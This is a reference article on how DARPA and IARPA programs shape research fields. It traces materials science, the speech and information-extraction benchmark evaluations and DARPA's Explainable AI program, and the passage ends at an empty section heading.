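# DARPA programs and the making of AI research fields, from Explainable AI onward

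## How a DARPA research program works, and what it means to create a field

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the part of the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, that pays outside researchers to attempt technical projects with a high chance of failure. The government founded it in 1958, as ARPA, after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite. The US intelligence agencies have had a counterpart, IARPA, since 2007. Since 2016, DARPA and IARPA have run programs on making AI systems understandable, safe and hard to subvert, including Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) and TrojAI.

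"Explainable AI" is now a common name for a research area, used by many people who never worked for DARPA. The names of some sister programs are rarely used outside the agency. For AI safety, it matters whether an agency can create a field or can only fund and label work that was coming anyway. If agencies can create fields, a government can commission research on a danger that few people study. Otherwise, it has to wait for researchers to take up the problem on their own.

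### The two agencies and their programs

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. According to an undated description on HeroX, a platform for prize competitions, the agency employs about 220 people across six technical offices. Nearly 100 of them are program managers, who run roughly 250 programs between them. A program is a research effort with a name, a budget, a fixed length and one official in charge. It usually pays several teams, which DARPA calls performers, to compete on the same problem.

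The program manager normally supplies the idea. According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, applicants for the job must submit a preliminary proposal for a new program that follows the "Heilmeier Catechism". George Heilmeier, the agency's director in the mid-1970s, asked people seeking funding these questions: what are you trying to do, how do people do it today, what is new in your approach, who cares, and how will you know whether it worked? Appointments last two years and can be extended to four. In that time the manager has to persuade the agency to back the idea, find the teams, and set what DARPA's *Program Managers* calls "the challenges and milestones".

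DARPA's *Our Research* says programs last three to five years on average, while a chapter of *The DARPA Model*, a book about the agency, gives four to six. Either way, a program can easily outlast its manager's appointment. When a program ends, the agency moves the money to other priorities. DARPA warns readers of its archive that the people who ran an old program may no longer be around to answer questions about it. Unless a new manager starts a follow-on program, nobody at the agency is responsible for looking after the researchers the original program brought together.

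IARPA works in much the same way as DARPA, but for the intelligence agencies. Congress and the White House reorganized those agencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and IARPA's *Our Mission* describes the new body, under the Director of National Intelligence, as an attempt to give them the kind of edge that DARPA had long given the military. IARPA funds research and hands the results to the agencies, which decide what to use. Its slide presentation on its methods lists measurable goals, independent testing, a length of three to five years and, where possible, published results and data. Jason Matheny, then its director, told an interviewer that many of the programs were tournaments between research teams (Corrin (2015), *How IARPA predicts the unpredictable*). Managers serve limited terms, as they do at DARPA; in 2020 IARPA's *Our Program Managers* listed Jeff Alstott as running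 three programs at once, including TrojAI. ODNI's *IARPA*, a page from the Director's office, says the agency "does not institutionalize programs". Neither agency, then, sets out to maintain a field, so if one appears, other people have to keep it going.

### The announcement

DARPA makes a program public through a Broad Agency Announcement (BAA), which describes a problem and invites proposals. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.016 Broad agency announcement* (2025) restricts BAAs to research, so an agency that wants a particular system or piece of hardware has to buy it another way. The same rule, which DARPA (2023) repeats in its guide for staff, allows managers to use a BAA only when they can reasonably expect meaningful proposals that take different technical approaches.

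A manager who can expect a range of serious proposals must believe that several groups already know enough to write them before DARPA announces the program. A program is therefore unlikely to create a field from nothing, but the groups may not yet think of themselves as working on the same thing.

The guide divides a BAA into four sections. The first describes the technical areas, which are the parts into which the manager has split the problem. In a BAA for a single program, it generally also gives goals, metrics and thresholds. The second lists the criteria reviewers will use to judge proposals, which are scientific and technical merit, relevance to DARPA's mission, whether the costs are realistic, and anything the manager adds. The other two cover submission instructions and special conditions. Proposers get at least 45 days to respond.

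Around the time of publication, the manager usually holds a Proposers Day, where potential performers hear the plan and look for partners. DARPA's guide encourages managers to circulate a draft beforehand and collect comments. IARPA's *Proposers' Days* explains that questions from the audience can help the manager refine the text before release. Researchers therefore have some influence over the definition they will later have to satisfy. DARPA's guide also forbids managers from replacing a proposer's ideas with their own or sharing a competitor's.

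The rest of a program follows from the document. At the Proposers Day for Explainable AI, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asked for about 8 to 12 teams to build systems and one team to work on the psychology of explanation, with a separate evaluator, a first phase on the teams' own test problems, a second on common ones, and an end date in 2021. (Research around shared tests is much older than that program; speech recognition had it in the 1980s.)

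A BAA can define a research subject because groups have to fit its terms to get funded. A group that studies how to summarize what a neural network has learned, for example, has to place that work in one of the technical areas, adopt the stated goal, and explain how it would do on the stated measure. Even the groups that lose have spent weeks describing their research in the program manager's vocabulary. The winners are affected more, because an evaluator compares them on the same tasks and they have to learn each other's methods to compete. The announcement therefore defines the subject and also determines, for a few years and a few dozen research groups at most, what counts as progress in it.

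Companies can also reach research agencies by routes other than BAAs. In July 2026 IARPA opened a Solutions Marketplace, a digital platform that connects companies with the needs of the intelligence agencies (Edwards, 2026, *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement*).

### Paying, naming, relabelling, creating

A program can pay for work that researchers would otherwise have done more slowly or not at all, and it can give that work a name. It can also cause relabelling, where researchers describe their existing work in the funder's terms and change nothing else. And it may create a field, which is a group of researchers who share a name, problems, venues and ways of judging results, and who carry on without any one funder.

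Each of these can increase the number of papers with the program's name in the title, and that increase is the evidence people cite most often. But it doesn't show whether a laboratory took up a new problem or only reworded its abstracts.

In *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, the sociologists of science Rip and Voß (2013) use "umbrella term" for a label that groups different lines of research and ties them to something policy makers want. Scientists use the term to ask for money, and officials use it to justify spending. At first the term is one of several proposals and may not last. If both groups settle on it, institutes and journals adopt it, funders set up schemes around it, and researchers who ignore it are at a disadvantage.

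Their main case is nanotechnology. The word dates from 1974, and in the 1980s and 1990s the engineer Eric Drexler promoted it as the name for a vision of building things molecule by molecule. Most scientists who worked at that scale did not need the word and were content to do materials science or supramolecular chemistry. The 1986 Nobel Prize for the scanning tunnelling microscope now appears in every history of nanotechnology, but neither the press release nor the winners' speech used the word. Then in 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Other countries joined a funding race, and research centres put "nano" in their names. Publishers had launched 18 journals on the subject by 1998 and 165 by 2010, of which 142 were still appearing. Drexler lost control of the term, and the newly funded mainstream dismissed the original vision as science fiction.

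Some of that was certainly relabelling. Rip and Voß note that centres had begun renaming themselves before 2000 and that the initiative reinforced the habit. In their second case, sustainability research, several names were in use and none became standard. There they describe a grey zone between dedicated new work and old work that scientists renamed to qualify for grants. They still think umbrella terms have lasting effects, because the institutes, journals and working relations between disciplines remain even if the term disappears when funding fashions change.

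This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for cause. The nanotechnology history draws on secondary literature, and the sustainability research history draws on documents and websites. Both also draw on the experience of two scholars who were active in the areas they describe. Neither history compares its case with similar research that never got a name. The scale also differs, since the nanotechnology initiative joined many ministries and agencies in one long effort, while a DARPA program is a single manager's project.

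### Five tests

The yardstick for the cases that follow is this reference's own and not an established standard. A program has created a field to the extent that:

1. people whom the program did not pay use its name for their own work;
2. the name has its own venues, posts or institutes;
3. researchers outside the program take up its problems and tests;
4. the work outlasts the money;
5. the work would not have happened, or not in that form, without the program.

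The first four can mostly be checked against public records. The fifth depends on what would have happened without the program, which nobody can observe. The closest available evidence is what researchers were publishing before the announcement, what other funders and companies were paying for at the same time, and what happened in places the money did not reach. A program can pass the first four and still fail the fifth if it gave a name to work that was already growing. Conversely, a test or dataset can spread widely while the program's name disappears.

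Agencies' own histories are least useful for the fifth test. IARPA's *About Us*, for instance, says its forecasting program "launched an entire industry of Superforecasting". The claim may be right, but the page offers no comparison that would show it.

None of the five tests measures a field's quality, and a field's name can spread even when the researchers who use it agree on little. In *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) argue that explainable AI, despite much activity, has struggled to become a stable field with agreed methods. They attribute this partly to one of the field's functions, which is to absorb criticism of AI and so make the technology easier to accept.

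### The precedent of materials science

DARPA's best claim to have founded a discipline is in materials science. In 1960 it gave the first three contracts for Interdisciplinary Laboratories to Cornell, Northwestern and the University of Pennsylvania, and nine more followed. DARPA's *Materials Science* states that this "helped establish" the field. A later DARPA slide presentation calls it the "Founding of the Materials Science Field" and gives figures for 1969 of $18.7 million, 600 faculty members and 2,400 graduate students. The historians Mody and Martin (2020), in *Materials Science*, accept a good part of this. Military planners wanted new materials for missiles and aircraft, the agency put physicists, chemists and metallurgists in shared buildings to train a new kind of graduate, and earlier campaigners such as Arthur von Hippel at MIT had not managed to start a sizable movement. But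 they call it an exaggeration to say that ARPA assembled the field alone. The University of Chicago had opened a similar institute just after the Second World War, which served as one of the models. In 1962 ARPA told the universities that they had largely defined "material sciences" themselves, by naming in their proposals the people they considered its core. When the National Science Foundation (NSF) took over the laboratories in 1972, a review found that much of the research was not interdisciplinary and in many cases was not materials research. Baker, in *Advances in Materials Research and Development*, credits a wider National Materials Program of the late 1950s.

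Materials science still does well on the first, second and fourth tests. By about 1970, some 28 American university departments had the phrase in their names, more than twice the number of ARPA laboratories. The Materials Research Society was founded in 1973 and later started a journal, and the field survived the loss of its military sponsor. Sweden provides partial evidence on the fifth test. It had plenty of materials research before the 1970s, mostly for its wood and iron industries, but Mody and Martin recount that interdisciplinary materials research arrived with scientists who had spent time in the United States and brought the label back. The research would have existed without ARPA, but the laboratories probably did a lot to group it into one discipline at that time.

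The comparison is too generous to a modern AI program, however, because a team in a four-year program gets a contract with an end date. The first laboratory contracts also ran for four years, but they were renewable. ARPA went on paying for over a decade, and the NSF then took over the funding. Mody and Choi, in *From materials science to nanotechnology*, say the scheme was new because it gave a peer group of university laboratories money steady enough to keep them stable. The universities also got buildings, shared instruments and a stream of graduate students.

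## Speech and language evaluations from 1986 and the origin of shared benchmarks

DARPA's speech and language research is a closer precedent for its AI programs than materials science, because the agency ran it as a series of separate programs with competing teams. From 1986, those teams worked on the same problem with the same data, and an outside body scored them. Machine learning researchers now routinely work this way, and many of their tests have public leaderboards. DARPA adopted the method because the subject had such a bad reputation that officials needed a way to justify funding it.

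### How the money stopped and started again

Before 1966 several US agencies paid for research on machine translation. The National Science Foundation spent about $6.6 million, according to figures published by the National Academies, and the CIA gave Georgetown University another $1.3 million. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, led by John Pierce of Bell Labs, then reviewed the work in its report, ALPAC (1966). The committee found that the country had enough human translators, according to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022). It also found that people read machine translations more slowly and understood less of them, even after an editor had corrected the text. It recommended that the government support linguistics as a science and build tools to help human translators.

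In 1969 Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment", complaining that people built elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything definite.

Accounts differ on how long funding stopped, partly because they concern different technologies. For machine translation, *ALPAC* (Hutchins 1996) says the US went about twenty years without substantial funding, but a later work by Hutchins says only "more than a decade". People kept using existing systems. Troike (1976) noted that programs at Oak Ridge and Wright-Patterson Air Force Base still produced thousands of usable translations a year, based on research nearly twenty years old.

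DARPA started a five-year program called Speech Understanding Research in 1971, two years after Pierce's letter. The letter did not prevent that program, but it may well have made a successor harder to defend. Cieri and colleagues put a ten-year break in DARPA's speech funding after the program, from the mid-1970s. DARPA did not give up on language research altogether. Senior academics interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered "patient money" from the agency, with no required deliverables, in the years before benchmarks.

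Charles Wayne, a DARPA program manager, got speech recognition funded again in 1986 by promising objective tests. If a neutral body scored every team on the same data, a good demonstration could no longer pass for progress, and DARPA could show its sponsors a falling error rate. Church and Hestness (2019) say in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other sort of program could have won funding in America at the time. That is an insider's judgement, since Kenneth Church had been a graduate student during the boom of the late 1970s, but it fits Pierce's earlier complaints. Some engineers who agreed with Pierce still thought the project was hopeless, even with objective tests.

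### How a common task works

Researchers call Wayne's arrangement the common task method. David Pallett's notes on its first rounds show how much a fair test required. Pallett worked at the National Bureau of Standards, the government measurement laboratory that became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988.

The teams began with the same training data, which were recordings Texas Instruments made of people reading sentences aloud. The sentences came from a set of 2,800 that the research company BBN had developed with a vocabulary of 991 words.

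The Bureau then chose test sentences that the teams had not used before. For the June 1988 round, it picked 25 sentences from each of 12 speakers and reserved another set for future rounds (Pallett, 1988, *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA*). Eight of the 12 speakers also appeared in recordings that teams might have used to train systems meant to work for any speaker, so several researchers met in May and agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers. Without that agreement, a team could have scored well because its system had been trained on the test speakers' voices.

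The teams also needed a common way of scoring, but they had no agreed software at the first test, in March 1987. BBN's system wrote "San Diego" as two words, while the official word list had it as one. Carnegie Mellon's system sometimes returned "CITRUS-1", a label for one pronunciation of "citrus". A plain comparison would have marked both as errors. The Bureau wrote its own scoring program, using the best features of several teams' programs, and sent it to everyone.

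The Bureau was a neutral tester because it had no recognition system in the contest and so nothing to gain from a test that favored one approach. NIST later ran evaluations well beyond the original program. Its *Benchmark Tests* lists evaluations of speaker and language recognition from 1996 and of machine translation from 2001.

Each round ended with a meeting where teams had to report what they had changed and how much each change had helped. A team with a poor score could then copy the winner's methods. Participants also argued about the data and the test itself, and altered them for the next round.

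The early rounds were less rigorous than this outline suggests. Pallett admits that the "random" test sentences were usually the first 25 on each speaker's tape. For the October 1987 round, the Bureau included sentences that BBN's system had got wrong in March so that the teams could demonstrate improvement, but nobody did the analysis.

### Word error rate

The score for speech recognition is the word error rate. A program lines up the system's transcript with the words the person spoke and counts the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions).

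Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Pallett gives figures typical of the best results in October 1987. For every 1,000 words spoken, a system made about 25 substitutions, 15 deletions and 25 insertions. The word error rate was therefore (25 + 15 + 25) / 1,000, or 6.5%. The same system got 96% of the spoken words right, because insertions do not reduce the number of correct words.

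The error rate can exceed 100%. If a person says "isn't" and the system writes "is not", the program counts two errors for one spoken word, a substitution and an insertion. Teams ran the tests with and without a grammar, a list of the words that could follow each word. Without a grammar, typical poor results were 78% substitutions, 1.5% deletions and 75% insertions, for an error rate of 154.5%.

The count is also biased because the program looks for the alignment with the fewest penalties, so chance matches can hide errors. A researcher named Hunt simulated a very bad recognizer whose true deletion rate was 26.9%, but the standard method reported 0.16%. The distortion was tiny for a good recognizer.

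Error rates fell on one task after another, but DARPA kept replacing the tasks with harder ones. Its programs moved from a vocabulary of 1,000 words to one of 64,000, and later from people reading aloud to news broadcasts and telephone calls. In the early 2000s, systems still got 25 to 30% of words wrong in telephone conversations, according to Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. DARPA then started a program to cut this rate to a fifth within five years, which would roughly match the rate systems had reached in 1987 on simple sentences read aloud. The 1987 systems made fewer errors than those of 2002 because their task was easier, not because they were better.

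A low error rate on a test also did not guarantee a low error rate elsewhere. Speech engineers had a rule of thumb that systems made two to four times as many errors in the field as in an evaluation. Decades later, Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021), in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, still found that systems with impressive scores struggled when applied to a different use.

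### Why groups joined without being paid

Many groups took part in the tests without DARPA funding, which is the strongest evidence in this history that a program can create a research community. Since DARPA wasn't paying them, these groups must have found the problem, or working alongside the other groups, worth their time.

The evaluations attracted participants partly because they provided data. In the early 1990s not even the largest companies could easily afford all the recordings and text they needed, and university groups risked having almost none. A small group could also use the tests to compare itself with the best laboratories, and learn at the meetings what those laboratories had done. *More than Marketing?* (2024) similarly concludes from histories of the period that clear goals and ready-made tasks made the field easier to enter.

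In 1992 DARPA paid to set up the Linguistic Data Consortium to look after the data. It chose the University of Pennsylvania as host and required the consortium to become self-supporting through membership and license fees. With that income, the consortium could keep serving researchers after any one program ended. Thirty years later, Cieri and colleagues counted more than 900 datasets in its catalog, which researchers had made or used in 91 programs.

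Speech and language researchers, however, had nearly continuous government funding for three decades, as one program followed another. Companies gradually took over the funding, and in 2017 an annual workshop on speech and language technology ran entirely on industry money for the first time. The case shows that repeated programs can build a lasting community, but it is much weaker evidence about what a single four-year program with no successor can do.

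### The Message Understanding Conferences

The best records of attendance come from the Message Understanding Conferences (MUCs), seven events between 1987 and 1998 at which teams compared programs for extracting facts from text. A Navy research center organized them with DARPA's support. Only groups that submitted a system for evaluation could attend. Grishman's *MUCking In, or Fifty Years in Information Extraction* (2025) counts 59 sites that took part at least once. The 16 entrants in 1995 included universities in Britain and Canada.

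Some of these groups clearly took part without the main contract. Grishman and Sundheim write in *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation* that most participants in the fifth conference spent six months on its tasks, while "a few", the contractors for the government's TIPSTER text program, had worked on them longer. The others may have had grants from elsewhere, so the number of entirely unfunded teams is uncertain.

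The first conference had ten short Navy messages and no formal evaluation. At the second, in 1989, each system had to fill in a form with ten slots, such as the type of event, its time and its place. The third moved to news reports of terrorism. Given an article about the kidnapping of a Colombian senator, a system had to record the date, the kidnappers, the victim and the city. The organizers scored it in two ways:

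- recall = correctly filled slots / slots in the answer key
- precision = correctly filled slots / (correctly filled + incorrectly filled slots)

If the answer key has ten filled slots and a system fills eight of them, six correctly, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. Reporting both scores keeps a system from doing well by guessing at every slot or by answering only the easiest ones.

By the fifth conference, in 1993, one task had 47 slots and more than 40 pages of documentation. The best system reached 57% recall and 64% precision. Participants had put so much work into the details of each form that the organizers doubted whether this work was leading to more general progress.

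In December 1993 DARPA convened researchers and officials to plan the sixth Message Understanding Conference (MUC). Ralph Grishman of New York University chaired the committee. The officials included George Doddington, who later co-wrote a description of the evaluation series that followed the MUCs. The group wanted a task that would be immediately useful in any subject area. They chose finding all the names of people, organizations and places in a text, and called it the "named entity" task. Fifteen of the 16 entrants in 1995 attempted it. Nearly half scored above 90% on both recall and precision, and the best system had 96% recall and 97% precision.

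Sekine, a colleague of Grishman's at New York University, states that the term "named entity" was coined for the sixth of these conferences, in 1995. The proceedings support an origin in the conferences, since they contain a formal task definition, *Appendix C* (1995), with the term in its title. But Grishman and Sundheim describe volunteers marking up a trial article for the task in the spring of 1994, so the name probably dates from the planning in 1993 and 1994 and reached the wider field in 1995. Sekine relies on Grishman and Sundheim for the history, so the two accounts are not independent, and neither reports a search for earlier uses.

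Even so, an evaluation committee gave a research task its name, and researchers who took no part in the conferences now use that name for their own work. They have also extended the task to the names of chemicals, genes and species.

In the same history, Grishman and Sundheim make a more modest claim about the wider subject, information extraction. They say that the conferences substantially shaped it, whereas the *Biography of Ralph Grishman* credits Grishman and DARPA with "creating" it. They also list work that came before the first conference. Naomi Sager at New York University was already extracting information from medical records, and the Naval Research Laboratory was doing the same with reports of equipment failures. Sager later continued the medical research with money from the National Science Foundation and the Library of Medicine. So the research would have existed without DARPA,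 probably as separate projects, each with its own documents and no way to compare results.

### Objections to constant testing

Some speech researchers disliked Wayne's method from the start. They complained that it was like being in first grade again, with somebody telling them exactly what to do and then testing them over and over. But once they had the data and the scoring program, they could run the test themselves after each change to a system, and those who had resented two official tests a year ended up testing every hour.

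A drawback of hourly testing is that it rewards changes that raise the score quickly. Government officials raised this worry at a DARPA workshop in 1992. Wayne records in *Session 14* that John Prange of the National Security Agency was concerned that so many speech groups used variations on one statistical technique, the hidden Markov model, and that evaluation might be pushing work toward whatever was easy to evaluate. Tim Anderson, who worked on speech for the Air Force, suspected that the yearly tests kept researchers using hidden Markov models. A visitor said that frequent evaluations might be encouraging people to "hug the shore" instead of trying risky, long-term research.

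A senior researcher answered that less emphasis on evaluation would destroy progress, and that new ideas would come from choosing harder problems and data. An official in the audience added that anyone with an unconventional approach still needed a way to show that it helped. Both replies are sound but incomplete, because a new approach may need several years to beat a mature one, and a yearly test will count against it until then.

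The experience of Grishman's own team supports the critics. For two decades the New York group had built its systems on a full grammatical analysis of each sentence. Teams at the sixth conference had about a month to adapt to a new subject, and the full analysis was too slow for the repeated trial runs they needed. The New York team replaced it with simple pattern matching, which others had already used successfully, and did relatively well. Grishman calls the new method an experiment, and parts of the old grammar survived in it, but the timetable had helped determine which kind of linguistics the team did.

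The organizers worried that systems relied on shallow patterns, so they planned three tests of deeper understanding for the same conference. Systems would have to identify which sense of a word the writer meant, how the parts of a sentence fitted together, and which phrases referred to the same person or thing, a task called coreference. All three tests proved hard to define, and only coreference made it into the evaluation. Seven groups entered it, compared with 15 for named entities. Organizers can use a test to direct attention to a neglected problem, but only if people can first agree on what counts as a right answer.

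The method has since spread far beyond DARPA, and it continues to draw criticism. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, object to what they call SOTA-chasing (from "state of the art"), the practice of publishing papers that report a record score but contribute little of lasting value. They say it drives linguists and psychologists away from conferences on language technology, and that inflated claims of superhuman performance could cause another collapse in funding. Church had helped revive data-driven methods in the early 1990s, when few papers had an evaluation section. A decade later nearly all did, and Church came to think that the movement had left too little room for anything else.

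Church and Kordoni don't want to abolish shared tests. They blame a lack of leadership and poor reviewing, and they praise TREC, a long-running series of text retrieval evaluations whose participants sign a form that forbids them to advertise their results. The MUCs had a similar rule against disclosing other sites' scores. On this view, the older evaluations worked better because their organizers kept the competition under control and made the teams learn from each other.

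Critics also complain more broadly that benchmarks narrow the range of methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports an argument by Koch and Peterson that several approaches to AI faded after about 2014 partly because the usual tests suited deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with more data and computing power. The 1992 panel had the same worry about hidden Markov models. Both favored methods also worked very well, so it is hard to tell how much of the narrowing came from the tests and how much from other methods performing worse.

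### From DARPA's tests to leaderboards

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the use of shared benchmarks from DARPA's speech program to machine learning in general. The program led to TIMIT, an influential speech recognition benchmark. The use of benchmarks later spread to other subjects, and the ImageNet competition in image classification, which ran from 2010 to 2017, became a showcase for deep learning.

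Accounts differ on how much credit DARPA deserves for this method. In *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (2016), Mark Liberman says that DARPA "invented" it. His is a participant's account, since he belongs to the data consortium that DARPA founded and wrote a history of the research with Wayne. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) instead credits DARPA with the authority and money to make the method normal, and notes that Bill Highleyman had outlined many of its principles in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters. Church and Hestness point out that information retrieval researchers had shared tasks in the 1960s. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) divides the credit between Wayne and Fred Jelinek of IBM, which supplied data.

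Many of the people interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* had lived through the rise of benchmarks and dated it later, to the late 1990s and early 2000s. One credited Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and made metrics a condition of funding. Others pointed to the arrival of statistical methods, or said the field had grown too large to follow through personal contacts.

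DARPA paid rival laboratories to take the same test every year, with a tester that none of them controlled. A single company would have found that hard to arrange, so shared benchmarks would probably have spread more slowly without the agency. Saying that DARPA invented them is too strong, because the idea was available before 1986 and IBM had its own reasons to pursue it.

The version that spread also leaves out parts of Wayne's. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* lists four parts of a modern benchmark: a problem, a dataset split for training and evaluation, a metric and a public leaderboard. The list does not include a neutral tester or a meeting where teams explain their methods. DARPA and IARPA have not applied the older method uniformly. IARPA's TrojAI had a leaderboard, while DARPA's Explainable AI abandoned the common problems planned for its second phase.

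## The Explainable AI program, 2015 to 2021

With Explainable AI, or XAI, DARPA applied a little-known name to research that many groups were starting separately. Its speech programs had brought a shared test to a subject that already had a name.

### Earlier uses of the name

AI researchers have worked on explanation since the 1970s. Mycin, a program from that decade, diagnosed illnesses using a complex set of hand-written rules. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) reports that the developers of such expert systems realized early on that doctors would not take a diagnosis on faith, so they added a way to show how the program had reached it.

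Showing the steps was often not enough. Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems* describes a project at the University of Southern California that tried to supply reasons too. Its prototype advised programmers on how to improve their code, for example by replacing the command "setq" with "setf". A conventional expert system would have contained only the rule, so it could have repeated the rule to a user but not justified it. The researchers made their system derive each rule from general principles and record the derivation, so it could tell the user that "setf" is the more general command, which makes the program easier to maintain. DARPA sponsored this work through NASA, more than twenty years before the XAI program.

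The 2004 paper is the usual source for the name. It describes Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that trained US Army captains to lead an infantry company in a city. After a mission, the player could click on any soldier in the replay and choose one of five questions about what the soldier's platoon was doing. The game answered by filling in a template, such as one listing the two steps of clearing a building. It could not explain why troops should secure the perimeter before entering, because nobody had given it the reason. Early versions also explained what smaller units were doing. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep players' attention on the platoons and partly because they revealed behavior that didn't match Army doctrine.

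*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits van Lent and colleagues with the first use of the abbreviation "XAI", and the dictionary site Word Spy also dates its earliest citation to 2004. The credit seems right for the abbreviation, but the idea and the word "explainable" are older, since their 2004 paper cites Mycin and the Explainable Expert Systems project. Members of the same group kept the name for later work, including *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues.

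DARPA knew of this work and cited the 2004 paper and a follow-up in its 2016 announcement. But the game's developers were explaining instructions that people had written, while DARPA wanted explanations of models that had learned from data and had no such instructions. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha say the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that gave people effective explanations, and because the team was interested in the psychology of explanation.

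### From idea to contracts

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), an editorial in which the program's managers recount its history, dates the idea to 2015, when neural networks had become much better at recognizing images but nobody could say in detail how they did it. DARPA spent a year surveying researchers and working out the program's goals. David Gunning, the program manager, prepared slides on the program for a workshop at a large AI conference in the summer of 2016, and researchers still cite them (for example, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026).

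DARPA released the announcement on August 10, 2016, held the Proposers Day the next morning, and set a November 1 deadline for proposals. Work began in May 2017. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. Gunning left the program in 2019, and Matt Turek ran it until it ended in 2021.

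Gunning told proposers to expect $800,000 to $2 million per team per year. For eleven teams over four years, that is roughly $35 million to $88 million, or $9 million to $22 million a year. Actual spending may have differed, and the estimate excludes the psychology team, the evaluator and DARPA's own costs. ARPA's materials laboratories received $18.7 million in 1969, when a dollar bought several times as much, so XAI was much smaller in real terms.

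### Whom the explanations were for

Gunning's BAA said that explanations should serve an end user, meaning someone who depends on an AI system's output to do a job. One of its two main examples was an intelligence analyst who receives items that an algorithm has picked out of large amounts of video and other data. Many are false alarms, and the algorithm may become less accurate as the data change, so the analyst has to decide which items deserve more work. The other was a test operator who has to decide how to use a new autonomous system, such as a drone, on future missions, perhaps in conditions its designers did not plan for.

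Both people must make a decision, and a useful explanation helps them make it well. DARPA therefore wanted users to "appropriately trust" a system, which includes knowing when to ignore it. An explanation that makes an analyst more confident in a false alarm has failed, however clear it is. In the BAA, DARPA hoped that users would understand individual decisions, learn the system's general strengths and weaknesses, and predict what it would do next. The BAA also mentioned letting users correct mistakes, but Gunning listed that as "extra credit" in his slides because most machine learning methods of the time could not support it.

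Researchers on the program saw its focus on users as distinctive. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), an account by participants, stresses that DARPA wanted explanations that made sense to a system's users as well as its developers. The two groups may need different explanations. An engineer looking for a fault wants to know what is happening inside the model, while a drone operator mostly needs to know whether it will work in fog.

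The BAA also excluded work on user modeling or visual data analysis unless that work helped explain machine learning to end users. This gave groups in those areas a reason to relabel or change their projects.

### Three technical strategies

The BAA suggested three ways to make machine learning explainable, while leaving proposers free to combine them or try something else.

Deep explanation meant changing a neural network, or adding to it, so that it produced explanations along with its answers. Researchers could train a second network to write a sentence about the first one's output, much as other networks write captions for photographs. In a program update from November 2017, Gunning showed a picture of a bird with a sentence identifying it as a downy woodpecker because it was black and white with a red spot on its crown. But such a sentence can fit the picture without giving the real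 reason for the answer, since the first network may have relied on something else, such as the tree trunk. The team led by Raytheon BBN tried to get closer to the real cause by matching individual units inside a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, then building the explanation from the units that had been active.

A second strategy, interpretable models, used methods whose structure people can read. The BAA's examples included Bayesian rule lists, which are short series of if-then rules learned from data. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas worked on models that combine logic with probability and that users can inspect, correct and supplement with background knowledge.

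In model induction, researchers leave the original model alone and treat it as a black box. They feed it inputs, record the outputs, and fit a simpler model to the results. The BAA's example was LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had made public in February 2016, six months before the announcement. LIME explains one output at a time. If a model rates a film review as probably positive, for instance, LIME estimates which words led to that rating:

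1. It makes many altered copies of the review, each with some words deleted at random.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original review.
4. It fits a simple formula, a weighted sum of a few words, to the outputs.
5. It shows the user the weights.

Some invented numbers make the idea clearer. Suppose that only two words in the review matter, "great" and "dull". The model gives the full review a 0.6 probability of being positive. Without "great" the figure is 0.2, without "dull" it is 0.9, and without either it is 0.5. One formula fits all four results:

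probability = 0.5 + 0.4 (if "great" is present) − 0.3 (if "dull" is present)

The explanation is that "great" raised the rating by 0.4 and "dull" lowered it by 0.3.

Real models rarely follow such a formula exactly. LIME therefore looks for the simple formula g that best matches the complicated model f near the input in question. It chooses g to make this total as small as possible:

sum over all altered copies of [closeness to the original × (output of f − output of g)²] + penalty for complexity of g

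The weights apply only to that review and close variants of it, so "dull" might count for much less in another review. They also depend on how LIME alters the text and how it measures closeness to the original. Because LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, it can show which words changed the result but not how the model processed them.

Other teams used different versions of model induction. A team led by Charles River Analytics built a causal model by adding and removing concepts a person would recognize and measuring the effect on a network. Rutgers explained an output by choosing training examples to show the user. A user might see that a program had labelled a face as angry because the face resembled one set of faces and differed from another.

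The BAA also invited work that would use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. This was risky given the program's goal, because a plausible story can be false, and a user who believes it will trust the system for a bad reason.

For all three strategies, the BAA could cite methods that researchers had already published. DARPA cannot take credit for LIME in particular, because the researchers who developed it worked at the University of Washington, which is not among the institutions that Gunning and Aha list for the eleven teams.

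### Accuracy against explainability

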